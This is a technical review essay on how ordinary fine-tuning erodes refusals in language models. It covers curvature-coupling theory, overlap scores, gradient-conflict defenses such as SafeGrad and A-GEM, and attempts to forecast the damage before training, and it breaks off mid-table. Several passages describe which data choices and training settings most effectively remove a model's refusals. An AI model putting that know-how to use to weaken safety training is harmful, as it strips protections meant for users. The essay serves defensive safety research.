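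Some defenses find the sensitive directions once and then remove any movement along them from every update, which in this example means holding y at zero.

| Safe region | Safety loss at t = 2, ordinary fine-tuning | Safety loss at t = 2, y held at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.0 | 0 |
| Curved | 0.0002 | 2.0 |

A defense that leaves the sensitive directions out of every update works completely when the safe region is straight, however strong the coupling is, because training can't move along those directions. But the defense causes the damage if the region curves. Springer and colleagues argue that curvature will eventually defeat such defenses unless they keep updating the directions. That is true only if the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move, and curvature of the fine-tuning loss alone is not enough.

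The paper's appendix considers rotation and adds a requirement that the coupling be stronger than the rotation's effect. The curved example doesn't meet this requirement. The main text treats rotation as changing only constants and smaller terms, which understates how much depends on it.

Springer and colleagues say the law explains why safety seems to collapse suddenly. A fourth-power curve starts flat and then climbs steeply, but pass-or-fail scoring can also make a gradual change look sudden. They don't plot safety loss against training time in any of their experiments. To test the law directly, researchers could save a model at regular intervals and check whether doubling the training time multiplies the early rise in safety loss by about 16, as the law predicts, or about 4.

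### Has anyone measured the coupling?

The theory depends on γ, and the paper gives no value for it in the main text or appendix. Springer and colleagues propose that developers estimate γ before training to assess the risk, but they call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive.

It may be less costly than that. The matrix H is far too large to compute for a language model, but the condition needs only the product Hg, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

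Hg ≈ [g(θ₀ + hg) − g(θ₀)] / h,

where h is a small number and g(θ) is the gradient at weights θ. The square of γ is then roughly the average of (s · Hg)² over a sample of safe answers, each with its own vector s. The result would be an advance predictor, since it needs only the starting model, the new data and some safe answers. Whether the estimate would be accurate enough to rank real datasets is unknown. Gradients from small samples are noisy, and dividing their difference by a small h amplifies numerical error.

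The closest thing to an independent test is *A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility*, which reports experiments on Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of narrow data and its original training data, then trained it on the original data alone. At each step of the second stage, they split the change in loss on the narrow data into a first-order part, from the dot product of the two datasets' gradients, and a second-order part, from curvature. The second-order part mattered more when the mixture had contained a larger share of narrow data. The researchers conclude that curvature can erase a fine-tuned behavior even when the gradients do not conflict.

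This supports only half of the theory. They measured the curvature of the loss on the behavior being forgotten, which corresponds to the safety loss, rather than the curvature of the loss on the new data. The result therefore fits the formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, in which movement along a sharp direction does damage without any first-order conflict. It isn't evidence that the new task's curvature turns training toward those directions. The forgotten behavior also wasn't a refusal.

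*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes a competing explanation that doesn't involve coupling, in which later fine-tuning pulls a model back along a persistent direction that early training established. If so, very different harmless datasets should move a model in much the same direction, and developers could find that direction from the model's training history. If coupling is the cause, the direction should depend on the new dataset. Wang, Zhang and colleagues saw drift with both Alpaca and Dolly, which fits a persistent direction somewhat better, but their experiment lacked a control.

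### Does safety depend on only a few directions?

The full Fisher matrix of a model with 3 billion weights would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so Springer and colleagues treated each weight matrix separately and used random projection to shrink its gradient to 4,096 numbers. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of requests and answers with safety labels. In every module they examined, a few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest.

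A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, so some of this concentration comes from the method. The steep fall within those 100 is more informative, but it needs to be compared with results from data unrelated to safety. Guo and colleagues made this comparison in their own experiments, using 100 refusals and 100 answers to science questions. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49.1% of the total of the top 64 for the refusals and 27.1% for the science answers. The top five accounted for 65.7% and 51.6%, respectively.

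So both skills depend on relatively few directions, and refusals depend on somewhat fewer. But refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, and similar answers give similar gradients, which would make F look concentrated even if safety did not depend on unusually few directions. A set of equally repetitive harmless answers would be a better control.

Low-rank sensitivity also requires those few directions to be sharp, but Guo and colleagues found that models became a hundred times flatter after safety training. According to the theory, that should make them much harder to damage. In the two-weight case, lowering λ from 100 to 1 reduces the safety loss at t = 2 from 2.0 to 0.02. Yet their safety-trained models lost most of their refusals after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Sharpness returned to the last layers during that fine-tuning, so the Fisher matrix of the starting model may greatly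 underestimate how sensitive the model will become.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* concludes, as its title indicates, that safety does not occupy identifiable directions of its own. This doesn't refute the Alignment Instability Condition, which requires safety to depend on few directions but allows other skills to depend on them too. If other skills do, ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to move along those directions and less likely to start out orthogonal to them. Blocking them would then also interfere with learning the new task.

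### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues also turned the Fisher matrix into a score for comparing fine-tunes. For each weight matrix, they took the change ΔW between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, wrote it as a single vector and shrank it with the same random projection R that they had used for F:

Overlap Score = (R ΔW)ᵀ F (R ΔW).

Apart from the projection and a factor of ½, this is the formula for the rise in safety loss. They tested it on seven datasets and two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Three datasets were ordinary: SAMSum, 100 random Alpaca examples and 100 random GSM8K problems. The other four were the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues selected by gradient, 100 examples of risky financial advice, 100 of bad medical advice, and 100 openly harmful examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' answers to the 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1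 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, all weights | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama-3.2, all weights | Llama-3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, chosen by gradient | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
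| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the Overlap Score was clearly higher for the financial, medical and openly harmful data than for the three ordinary datasets. It did not clearly separate the gradient-selected Alpaca examples from the ordinary data, even though those examples raised Llama-3.2's harmfulness as much as the bad medical advice did. Springer and colleagues suggest that the variety of Alpaca's subjects or noise from the projection could be responsible.

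The Alpaca selection, which the score missed, is the most relevant case for safety erosion. The researchers group it with the financial and medical advice as "seemingly benign," but bad medical advice is harmful content that anyone reading the files could flag. Only the Alpaca selection in that group would pass such a reading. GSM8K is also a difficult case because training on it raised Qwen3's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the figure for bad medical advice, even though its overlap was low.

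With LoRA, the Overlap Score did not track harmfulness well for either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weight matrices, so the Fisher matrix of the starting model no longer describes which directions matter. But the formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ should apply to any small change in the weights, including one made with LoRA. Its failure here suggests that either the changes were too large for a local approximation or the estimate of F was too rough.

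The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment using only the dataset and a stored Fisher matrix. As tested, the score can't predict risk before fine-tuning, because ΔW comes from a finished fine-tune. Replacing ΔW with the first gradient would remove the need for a finished fine-tune, but initial orthogonality would make the score close to zero in the cases the theory is meant to explain.

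Batra, Karuturi and colleagues report much better results with the same quadratic formula in *The Geometry of Forgetting*. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, predicted damage accounted for 99.1% of the variation in actual damage. These predictions also require the weight update, so they test the formula and not the ability to forecast damage before training. The close fit is less surprising if "damage" means divergence from the original answers, since that is what the formula approximates. Comparing the predictions with rates of harmful answers would be a harder test. Batra and colleagues also derive a quadratic law for damage over a series of fine-tunes, which need not conflict with the fourth-power law. Damage grows quadratically when the weights move repeatedly in one sensitive direction, and the fourth power arises only when the path starts at right angles to such directions.

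Weighting movement by sensitivity makes sense in principle. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose weights moved similar distances can differ greatly in how well they keep their broad abilities. But Springer and colleagues did not compare the Overlap Score with the plain squared length of ΔW. Longer updates tend to raise both, so that comparison would have strengthened their case for the Fisher matrix.

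### Can choosing the data prevent the damage?

Under Springer and colleagues' own theory, data filtering could help more than they suggest. They conclude that erosion is an intrinsic property of gradient descent, and they dispute the idea that better filtering can solve it. The Fisher matrix depends on the safe model, but g and H come from the fine-tuning data, so changing the data changes the coupling. In the two-weight case, data with c = 0.01 instead of 0.1 would lower the safety loss at t = 2 from 2.0 to 0.02. A developer who could estimate coupling could choose data to reduce it.

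The experiments also don't show that erosion is unavoidable. Llama-3.2 with LoRA had a harmfulness score of 1.10 after SAMSum and after GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before, although Springer and colleagues write that every fine-tune increased harmfulness. Filtering has also reduced damage in other studies, including one in which Reddy and colleagues removed a fifth of Tulu 3. In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026), removing the training examples closest to a model's internal features for toxic content reduced emergent misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing random examples did. These reductions are partial, so filtering with existing scores is not a complete solution, but none of the scores was designed to measure coupling.

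Four of the eight researchers who developed the theory have since described it more cautiously. In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (the title seems to belong to a different paper), Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) call the three parts of the condition sufficient for erosion, a weaker claim than "unavoidable," and the Fisher matrix a proxy for its severity. A dataset without curvature coupling might leave safety intact, or it might erode safety directly if its first gradient already points along the sensitive directions.

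## Is gradient conflict necessary for erosion, or does any fine-tuning cause it?

Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict makes safety erosion worse but isn't necessary for it. They trained models only on examples chosen not to conflict with safety, and the models still lost most of their refusals. Gradient scores are based on the idea that some harmless examples pull a model away from refusing and others don't. If that were right, these models should have stayed safe.

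### Training on the least conflicting examples

The experiment used three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The released model answered 6.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. The researchers gave the other two versions extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000, which brought the rate to 0% for both. They ranked Alpaca examples by two published methods and fine-tuned each version on the 100 lowest-ranked examples or on 100 random ones. Each run updated all the weights and lasted 25 steps (five epochs with batches of 20). The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning.

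| Extra safety training | Random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest by gradient size and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing the examples least similar to harmful data lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 9 to 29 points, but every model still answered more than half of the harmful requests. Elsewhere, fine-tuning on random examples left Qwen2.5-7B with a similarly high ASR, between 63.6% and 79.6%, depending on its safety training and on whether the data was Alpaca or Dolly.

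The paper states that the highest-ranked examples did comparable damage but gives no figures for them, so it is unclear how much the damage differs between the highest- and lowest-ranked examples. The results are also somewhat noisy. Averaged over two random seeds, the rates for random examples were 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6%, up to 4 points from those in the table. The one case where low-ranked examples did worse than random ones, 70.6% against 63.4%, is therefore weak evidence.

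### What the rankings measured

Neither ranking measures conflict with refusals. One compares each example's gradient with the gradient on openly harmful data, without safe anchors, and He and colleagues had already found that this one-sided score ranks examples poorly. Their lowest-ranked Alpaca examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, almost the same as the figures from Guo and colleagues, and adding safe anchors to the score removed most of that damage. Both studies used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but different models, requests and judges. Even if conflict were the main cause of erosion, the examples ranked lowest by this score would be expected to give a rate above 50%.

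The other ranking comes from Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*. It uses no anchors at all:

score(z) = log(‖∇ℓ(z)‖² + 1) + log(answer length + 1).

An example with a small gradient and a short answer scores low regardless of the gradient's direction, so training on low-scoring examples doesn't test whether erosion requires conflict.

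Guan and colleagues also report evidence that not all fine-tuning erodes safety. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the effect depended almost entirely on which examples were used. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the model averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning, 1.13 after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 3.47 after training on the 100 highest-scoring examples.

### Sharpening in the last layers

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuning damages a pathway near the output, where the model turns its recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. As evidence, they measured the sharpness of each weight matrix, defined as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness for refusals kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix of the last layer. When they repeated the measurement on a model trained to answer science questions, using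 its correct answers instead of refusals, the sharpness of the same matrix rose only 1.2-fold.

The sharpening could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. The researchers measured gradients on a fixed set of refusals, and those gradients grow as the refusals become less likely. For a single word with probability p, the squared slope of the loss with respect to the model's score for that word is (1 − p)², which grows about 11-fold if p falls from 0.90 to 0.67. The science model still answered 77.4% of its questions correctly, down from 90.9%, so gradients on its correct answers would be expected to grow less. This effect doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, so the location of the change may still be informative. Measuring sharpness after the first few steps, before refusals disappear, would help show which came first.

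Trying to prevent the sharpening gives mixed results. ASAM, a training method that favors flatter regions of the loss, lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 examples by 8 to 18 points in Llama and by 31 to 54 points in Qwen. It also preserved more of both models' general knowledge in most runs, so it may have lowered the ASR simply by making the training gentler.

The researchers also used activation patching, which copies internal activations from one model into another while both process the same request. For the first word of the answer, they measured the margin

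m = highest score of any refusal word − highest score of any compliance word.

Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin, and copying in the other direction made the safe model favor compliance. These results don't show where the damage occurred. The model computes the score of every possible first word from those activations, using only a final rescaling and the output matrix, so copying them would transfer the behavior wherever the damage was.

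Results from earlier layers are more informative. Copying activations restored more of the margin at deeper layers, and the most at the end. If the middle layers had done the damage, copying the activations just after them should have restored most of the margin. This suggests that the late layers did the damage, though the researchers patched only one position in the text, and later layers also use information from other positions.

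Training on ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, which suggests that the model still had most of what it needed to refuse. But this account mainly concerns where the damage occurs, so the conflict account could also be right about what in the data causes it. Conflicting gradients could do their damage in those same layers.

### How heavy was the training?

The Llama runs also damaged the model's general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after training on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training this destructive might remove refusals whichever harmless examples it used. Few customers would keep a model this damaged, so the result may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning.

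Results for Qwen2.5-7B partly answer this objection by showing that a model can lose most of its safety without losing much knowledge. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the model's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

With LoRA, however, the same amount of data did far less harm.

| Llama-3.1-8B, extra safety training | All weights, 100 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | All weights, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
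|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 examples | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| 10,000 examples | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

After 100 examples with LoRA, the released model was slightly safer than before fine-tuning, and its MMLU accuracy was almost unchanged at 68.2%. Damage from LoRA built up with more data. When all weights were trained, 25 steps did about as much damage as the 1,250 steps needed for 5,000 examples.

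LoRA may have preserved safety in this comparison because the model learned very little. The LoRA runs on 100 examples took only about 20 steps, and Guo and colleagues do not report how well either method learned to answer like Alpaca. A fairer test would compare runs that had learned the new data equally well.

A model can learn a new task well and lose little or no safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose among LoRA settings by accuracy on the new task. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.9% to 68.5%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. On a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.1%, and its rate of harmful answers fell to 3.6%.

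### Learning rate, batch size and training length

Kim and colleagues make the strongest case that training settings cause much of the damage. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of epochs and gradient accumulation, which averages gradients over several batches before each step. When smaller steps slowed learning, they trained for longer. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly with the best settings they found, tested on harmful requests from AdvBench.

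| Model | ASR, ordinary settings | ASR, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.0% | 18.3% |

Better settings cut the rate by 63% to 79%, but two of the models still answered more than one request in eight. With these settings, Llama's score on an instruction-following test rose slightly after fine-tuning on Dolly, from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10, but fell after Alpaca, from 4.98 to 4.67. All three models also did worse on complex harmless prompts. Some of the gain in safety may therefore come from the models refusing more often or learning less.

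The attack success rate (ASR) tended to rise as the weights moved further, which fits the idea of a safety basin. LoRA, which limits that movement, gave an ASR of 3.7% for Llama. Averaging the fine-tuned weights equally with the original ones brought the ASR below 3%.

Longer training doesn't always do more damage. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, Llama's ASR rose early and stayed high, but at a lower learning rate it fell from 15.6% to 8.6% as training continued. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that with LoRA, harmful answers usually became more common in the first two epochs and then rarer. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended near their starting rates on most tasks. The researchers say the reason for the recovery is unclear. The timing of a test matters because a run that looks dangerous after one epoch could look safe after five.

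Kim and colleagues' experiments also provide good evidence that the data matters. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on Orca, a collection of instructions answered with detailed explanations. The ASR was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000, compared with 18.5% after a similar number of Alpaca examples. The model followed instructions about equally well after Orca and Alpaca, so it had not simply failed to learn from Orca. Orca may contain some refusals, since the researchers do not describe removing any, and this could explain the low ASR.

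Orca was also the most similar of the three datasets to a public safety dataset. Hsiung and colleagues would predict the opposite, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Kim and colleagues consider too low to explain the result.

### Removing conflict during training

The rankings by Guo and colleagues use gradients from the starting model, but conflict can also appear later in training. Let g_user be the gradient on the user's data and g_safe the gradient on safe answers. By the first-order rule, very small steps can raise the safety loss only while g_user · g_safe is negative. Erosion through such steps therefore requires some conflict during training, even if there is none at the start. The rule is less reliable for larger steps and for Adam. It is still uncertain how much of the conflict is visible before training.

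Researchers can test the role of conflict by removing it at every step. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute both gradients on each batch. If their dot product is negative, they replace the user gradient with

g′_user = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe.

For example, if g_user = (3, −1) and g_safe = (0, 2), the result is (3, 0). The part that opposed safety is gone, and the rest is unchanged. The method then adds the safety gradient back with weight ρ:

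g_final = g′_user + ρ g_safe.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on sets of 1,000 examples in which 5% to 25% were openly harmful. With film reviews from SST2 as the harmless part, Gemma-3-4B gave unsafe answers to 49.4% of harmful requests on average after ordinary training and 4.0% after SafeGrad. Its accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.3% to 93.7%. When safety examples were mixed into the data without any projection, the rate of unsafe answers was 22.8%.

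The added safety gradient seems to provide much of this protection. One version gets that gradient from training on written refusals, while the full method gets it from matching all the original model's word probabilities. Both use the same projection rule, but with 20% harmful data the unsafe rate was 11.7% using refusals and 4.4% using the full method. With only ten safety examples, the rates were 31.5% and 4.6%. Raising ρ above 0.5 made little further difference, but the researchers did not try ρ = 0, which would have tested the projection alone.

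Their measurements also give reason to doubt that harmless data produces gradient conflict. The cosine between the two gradients was −0.16 when all the data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter of it was, and +0.02 when none was. Taken at face value, these values mean that harmless data would usually produce no conflict to remove.

Removing gradient conflict still protects models trained on harmless data. Alssum and colleagues used A-GEM, a simplified form of gradient episodic memory that applies the same projection without adding a safety gradient.

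| Harmless training data | ASR, ordinary | ASR, A-GEM | Task score, ordinary | Task score, A-GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 22.6% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| SST2 | 6.2% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 95.4% |

The programming result is the clearest, because almost all the damage disappeared while the model's score on the main coding test stayed the same. Smaller steps probably don't explain this, since the projection shortens the gradient by only 1.3% even at a cosine of −0.16, the strongest conflict that Yi and colleagues measured. Kim and colleagues also found that A-GEM protected Llama-2 on Dolly, with an ASR of 0.6% instead of 16.0%, but in that case the model's instruction-following score fell from 4.46 to 3.81.

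A positive average cosine is compatible with these results, since many individual steps could still conflict. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, found negative dot products in a large fraction of steps on SST2, although their safety objective also involves switching off some of the model's neurons. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) also points to conflict, reporting that gradient directions useful for the new task tend to align with harmful ones.

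These experiments suggest that the damage from harmless data depends largely on a small conflicting part of the updates, but they don't show that anyone could have identified that part before training. Unlike a score computed once before training, A-GEM recalculates the safety gradient as the weights change, so it can respond to conflict that didn't exist in the starting model.

### Data or training?

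Within a single study, changing either the data or the training can move the ASR by about 60 points or more. The effect of each depends on the other, so neither accounts for a fixed share of the damage. When Guo and colleagues trained all the weights at a high learning rate, even the lowest-ranked examples removed most refusals. With LoRA and 100 examples, the released model lost no safety, so there was no damage for a data score to explain. The data made the largest difference in the runs by Alssum and colleagues, which used LoRA for thousands of steps. Those runs also show that LoRA alone does not protect a model.

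The effect of gradient conflict is hard to separate completely from the effect of how far training moves the weights, because the data also affects that distance. GSM8K and SST2 both had 5,000 examples and the same number of steps, but GSM8K's worked solutions give the model much more to learn than SST2's one-word labels. Some of the 60-point gap between their rates may therefore come from the distance moved rather than from gradient conflict with safety.

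The results with Orca, with LoRA on small datasets and with settings chosen for task accuracy show that fine-tuning does not always erode safety. It is doubtful that only conflicting examples erode it, although the rankings used as evidence against this were poor measures of conflict. On present evidence, heavy training can erode safety with almost any ordinary instruction data, and under moderate training the choice of data matters most.

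## Can the damage from a whole dataset be forecast before training?

Most of the scores described so far, including SQSD from Wang, Zhang and colleagues and the one that Reddy and colleagues used to build SafeTulu, only rank examples. They don't predict a particular model's attack success rate (ASR) after training on a particular dataset. A company deciding whether to accept a customer's file needs that prediction, or at least a reliable comparison with other files.

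### Why example scores do not add up

An obvious approach is to add up the scores of all the examples. To see when this works, suppose training takes one step on example 1 and then one on example 2. Their gradients at the starting weights are g₁ and g₂, and H₁ and H₂ are the matrices of second derivatives of their losses. The first step changes the second example's gradient to about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the weights end at

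θ₀ − ηg₁ − ηg₂ + η²H₂g₁.

Adding up first-order scores accounts for everything except the last term, which is the effect of the first example on what the model learns from the second. In the reverse order, that term is η²H₁g₂. The loss on a harmful answer with gradient g′ therefore depends on the order, by about

η² g′ · (H₂g₁ − H₁g₂).

The interaction between one pair of steps is tiny. But a run of T steps contains about T²/2 pairs, so unless the interactions cancel out, their total grows with (ηT)², while the summed scores grow only with ηT. Adding scores therefore becomes less accurate as training length or the learning rate increases.

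Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested how large a weight change a local approximation can handle. They took models that knew a set of facts, fine-tuned them on new information, and tracked 64 of the old facts. Each fact has a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer, and the model has forgotten the fact once the margin falls below zero. They built a first-order model of every margin by nudging the weights during a reference run. In the main validation runs, the predicted effects of further nudges correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998. But five preregistered predictions of forgetting based on the first-order model failed. In Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than any for which they had checked the approximation.

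The same measurements could identify some facts as safe. Su and Zhang excluded every fact whose sensitivity to nudges changed during the run by more than its distance from being forgotten, then calculated a limit on the risk for the rest. This certified 24% of the facts as safe, and the models forgot none of them in 34,256 checks. The models also retained most of the excluded facts, so the method is very conservative. It also assumes plain gradient descent. With Adam, the effect of a nudge was no longer proportional to its size after about ten steps.

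### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) showed in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* how much the order of fine-tuning tasks matters for safety. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on code, German-language summarization and science questions, using 5,000 examples of each. Before fine-tuning, Mistral answered 52.1% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and Llama answered 5.8%. The table gives the attack success rate after each task.

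| Order of tasks | Mistral: first, second, third | Llama: first, second, third |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, science | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, science | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% |
| Code, science, summaries | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% |
| Science, code, summaries | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% |
| Summaries, science, code | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% |
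| Science, summaries, code | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% |

Every training order left the model less safe than it started, but Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% across six orderings of the same 15,000 examples. A forecast that adds up scores from the starting model would be the same for all six.

Adding up the measured effects of whole tasks doesn't work either. As the first task, code raised Llama's rate by 24.6 points, summaries by 22.9 and science questions by 4.6. Adding these increases to the starting rate gives 57.9%, higher than the final rate for any order. Science questions seemed almost harmless when they came first, but the two sequences that ended with them were the most damaging, with an average final rate of 47.7%. Code, by contrast, lowered the rate in both models whenever it came last.

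Most of these results come from a single random seed. Repeating one task order with three seeds gave standard deviations of 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama, both small compared with the differences between orders. The experiment used only three tasks, so it can't show whether training on science questions last is generally dangerous.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tested whether they could judge a model's safety from its activations. They measured the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, Mistral's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the original, and its ASR averaged 69.6% over three orders. Mixing helpful answers to harmless requests and written refusals into the training data rotated the direction about as far, to a similarity of 0.72, but gave an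 ASR of 1.0%. That model also refused 66.4% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, up from 13.0%. Training the model instead to match its original output scores on the same examples kept the similarity at 0.98 and left the ASR at 46.7%. Keeping the refusal direction nearly unchanged thus preserved Mistral's original behavior, including its many harmful answers, while a large rotation could accompany either a much safer model or a much less safe one.

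### One dataset in nine languages

The language of the data can change the outcome even when the content stays the same. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless English examples into eight other languages and fine-tuned six models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on each version. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with harmful requests in English.

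| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Training on Hindi data more than doubled Gemma's rate of compliance with harmful requests and more than halved Qwen's. Qwen's drop may reflect a general decline, since it also complied with fewer harmless requests. Still, a forecast based only on the meaning of the examples would miss the differences between languages.

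Training settings also changed how the datasets ranked. With the LoRA update scaled to a quarter of its usual strength, Gemma's rates were 44.1% for English, 36.8% for Portuguese and 44.8% for Hindi. Portuguese went from doing more damage than English to doing less, so a correct ranking of datasets may hold only for the settings that produced it.

Hawkins and colleagues tried a very simple predictor, the amount of material available online in each language. When they tested models in the language of training, this amount correlated with the change in harmful answers for Gemma-3-1B (0.70) and Llama-3.2-1B (0.84). The correlation was not significant for the other four models, or for any model tested in English.

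The language of the test also matters. Gemma-3-4B's safety hardly changed after English training, and training in most other languages made it safer on English tests. But after Portuguese training, it complied with about four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as it had before. A forecasting model fitted to English test results would be trained to classify the Portuguese dataset as safe.

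### Forecasting what a model will forget

Another approach is to learn from the results of earlier fine-tunes. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected language models' errors one at a time and predicted which earlier examples the model would get wrong after each correction. Their baseline flagged examples the model had often forgotten after earlier corrections, regardless of the new correction. A trained forecaster also compared each earlier example with the one being corrected. They measured both methods with the F1 score, which is 100 when a forecast finds every forgotten example without false alarms.

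When the researchers trained all the weights, the forecaster scored 67.2 on BART0 and only 51.5 on FLAN-T5, compared with 55.8 and 48.4 for the baseline. Both models are now outdated. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the BART0 scores fell to 50.1 for the forecaster and 46.2 for the baseline. Much more of the success therefore came from identifying which old examples were fragile than from predicting what the new data would do to them. A first-order formula that needs no training scored 69.6 on BART0 when only the output layer changed, and 43.3 when all the weights did.

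In a follow-up, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, recorded forgetting in a large table. For OLMo-7B, it had a row for each of 85 new tasks and a column for each of 141,876 texts like those from the model's original training. The simplest approximation of such a table is

forgetting of text j after task i ≈ αᵢβⱼ,

where αᵢ is how much damage the task does overall and βⱼ is how fragile the text is. This explained more than half of the variation in the OLMo models, and adding two more products of the same form explained at least 69%. Newer and more capable families of models were less regular.

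Similarity between a task and a text explained almost none of the variation in forgetting. On OLMo-1B, the correlation was 0.06 for the dot product of gradients and 0.02 for representation similarity. These correlations are for individual texts, where noise is large, so similarity scores could still be useful for groups of examples. But the results suggest that a record of past forgetting contains information that these scores miss.

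To forecast the effect of a new task, Jin and Ren measure forgetting on 30 texts and predict forgetting on the other texts from earlier tasks with similar patterns. In one setting this gave an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for guessing. But the 30 measurements require a model that has already trained on the new task for at least a few steps. The method therefore measures the overall damage, αᵢ, after training has begun, while an advance predictor of safety erosion would have to estimate it before training.

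It is easier to predict which examples a model is most likely to forget. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2-7B was trained on chemistry data, it forgot the most on instruction examples that its base version had predicted least well. If refusals follow the same pattern, those that depend most on safety training would disappear first, but the experiment did not examine refusals separately.

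### Imitating a fine-tune with activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast the effect of a whole dataset without changing any weights. They run every training example through the starting model and average the activations at the last token, which gives a vector h for each layer. While the model answers test requests, they replace its activations a with

a + αh,

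and count the unsafe answers. The idea is that pushing the activations toward the training data imitates what training on it would do.

The table compares their forecasts for Qwen3-14B with the unsafe rate after actual fine-tuning. The rate before fine-tuning was 40.75%.

| Training data | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, including safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
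| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

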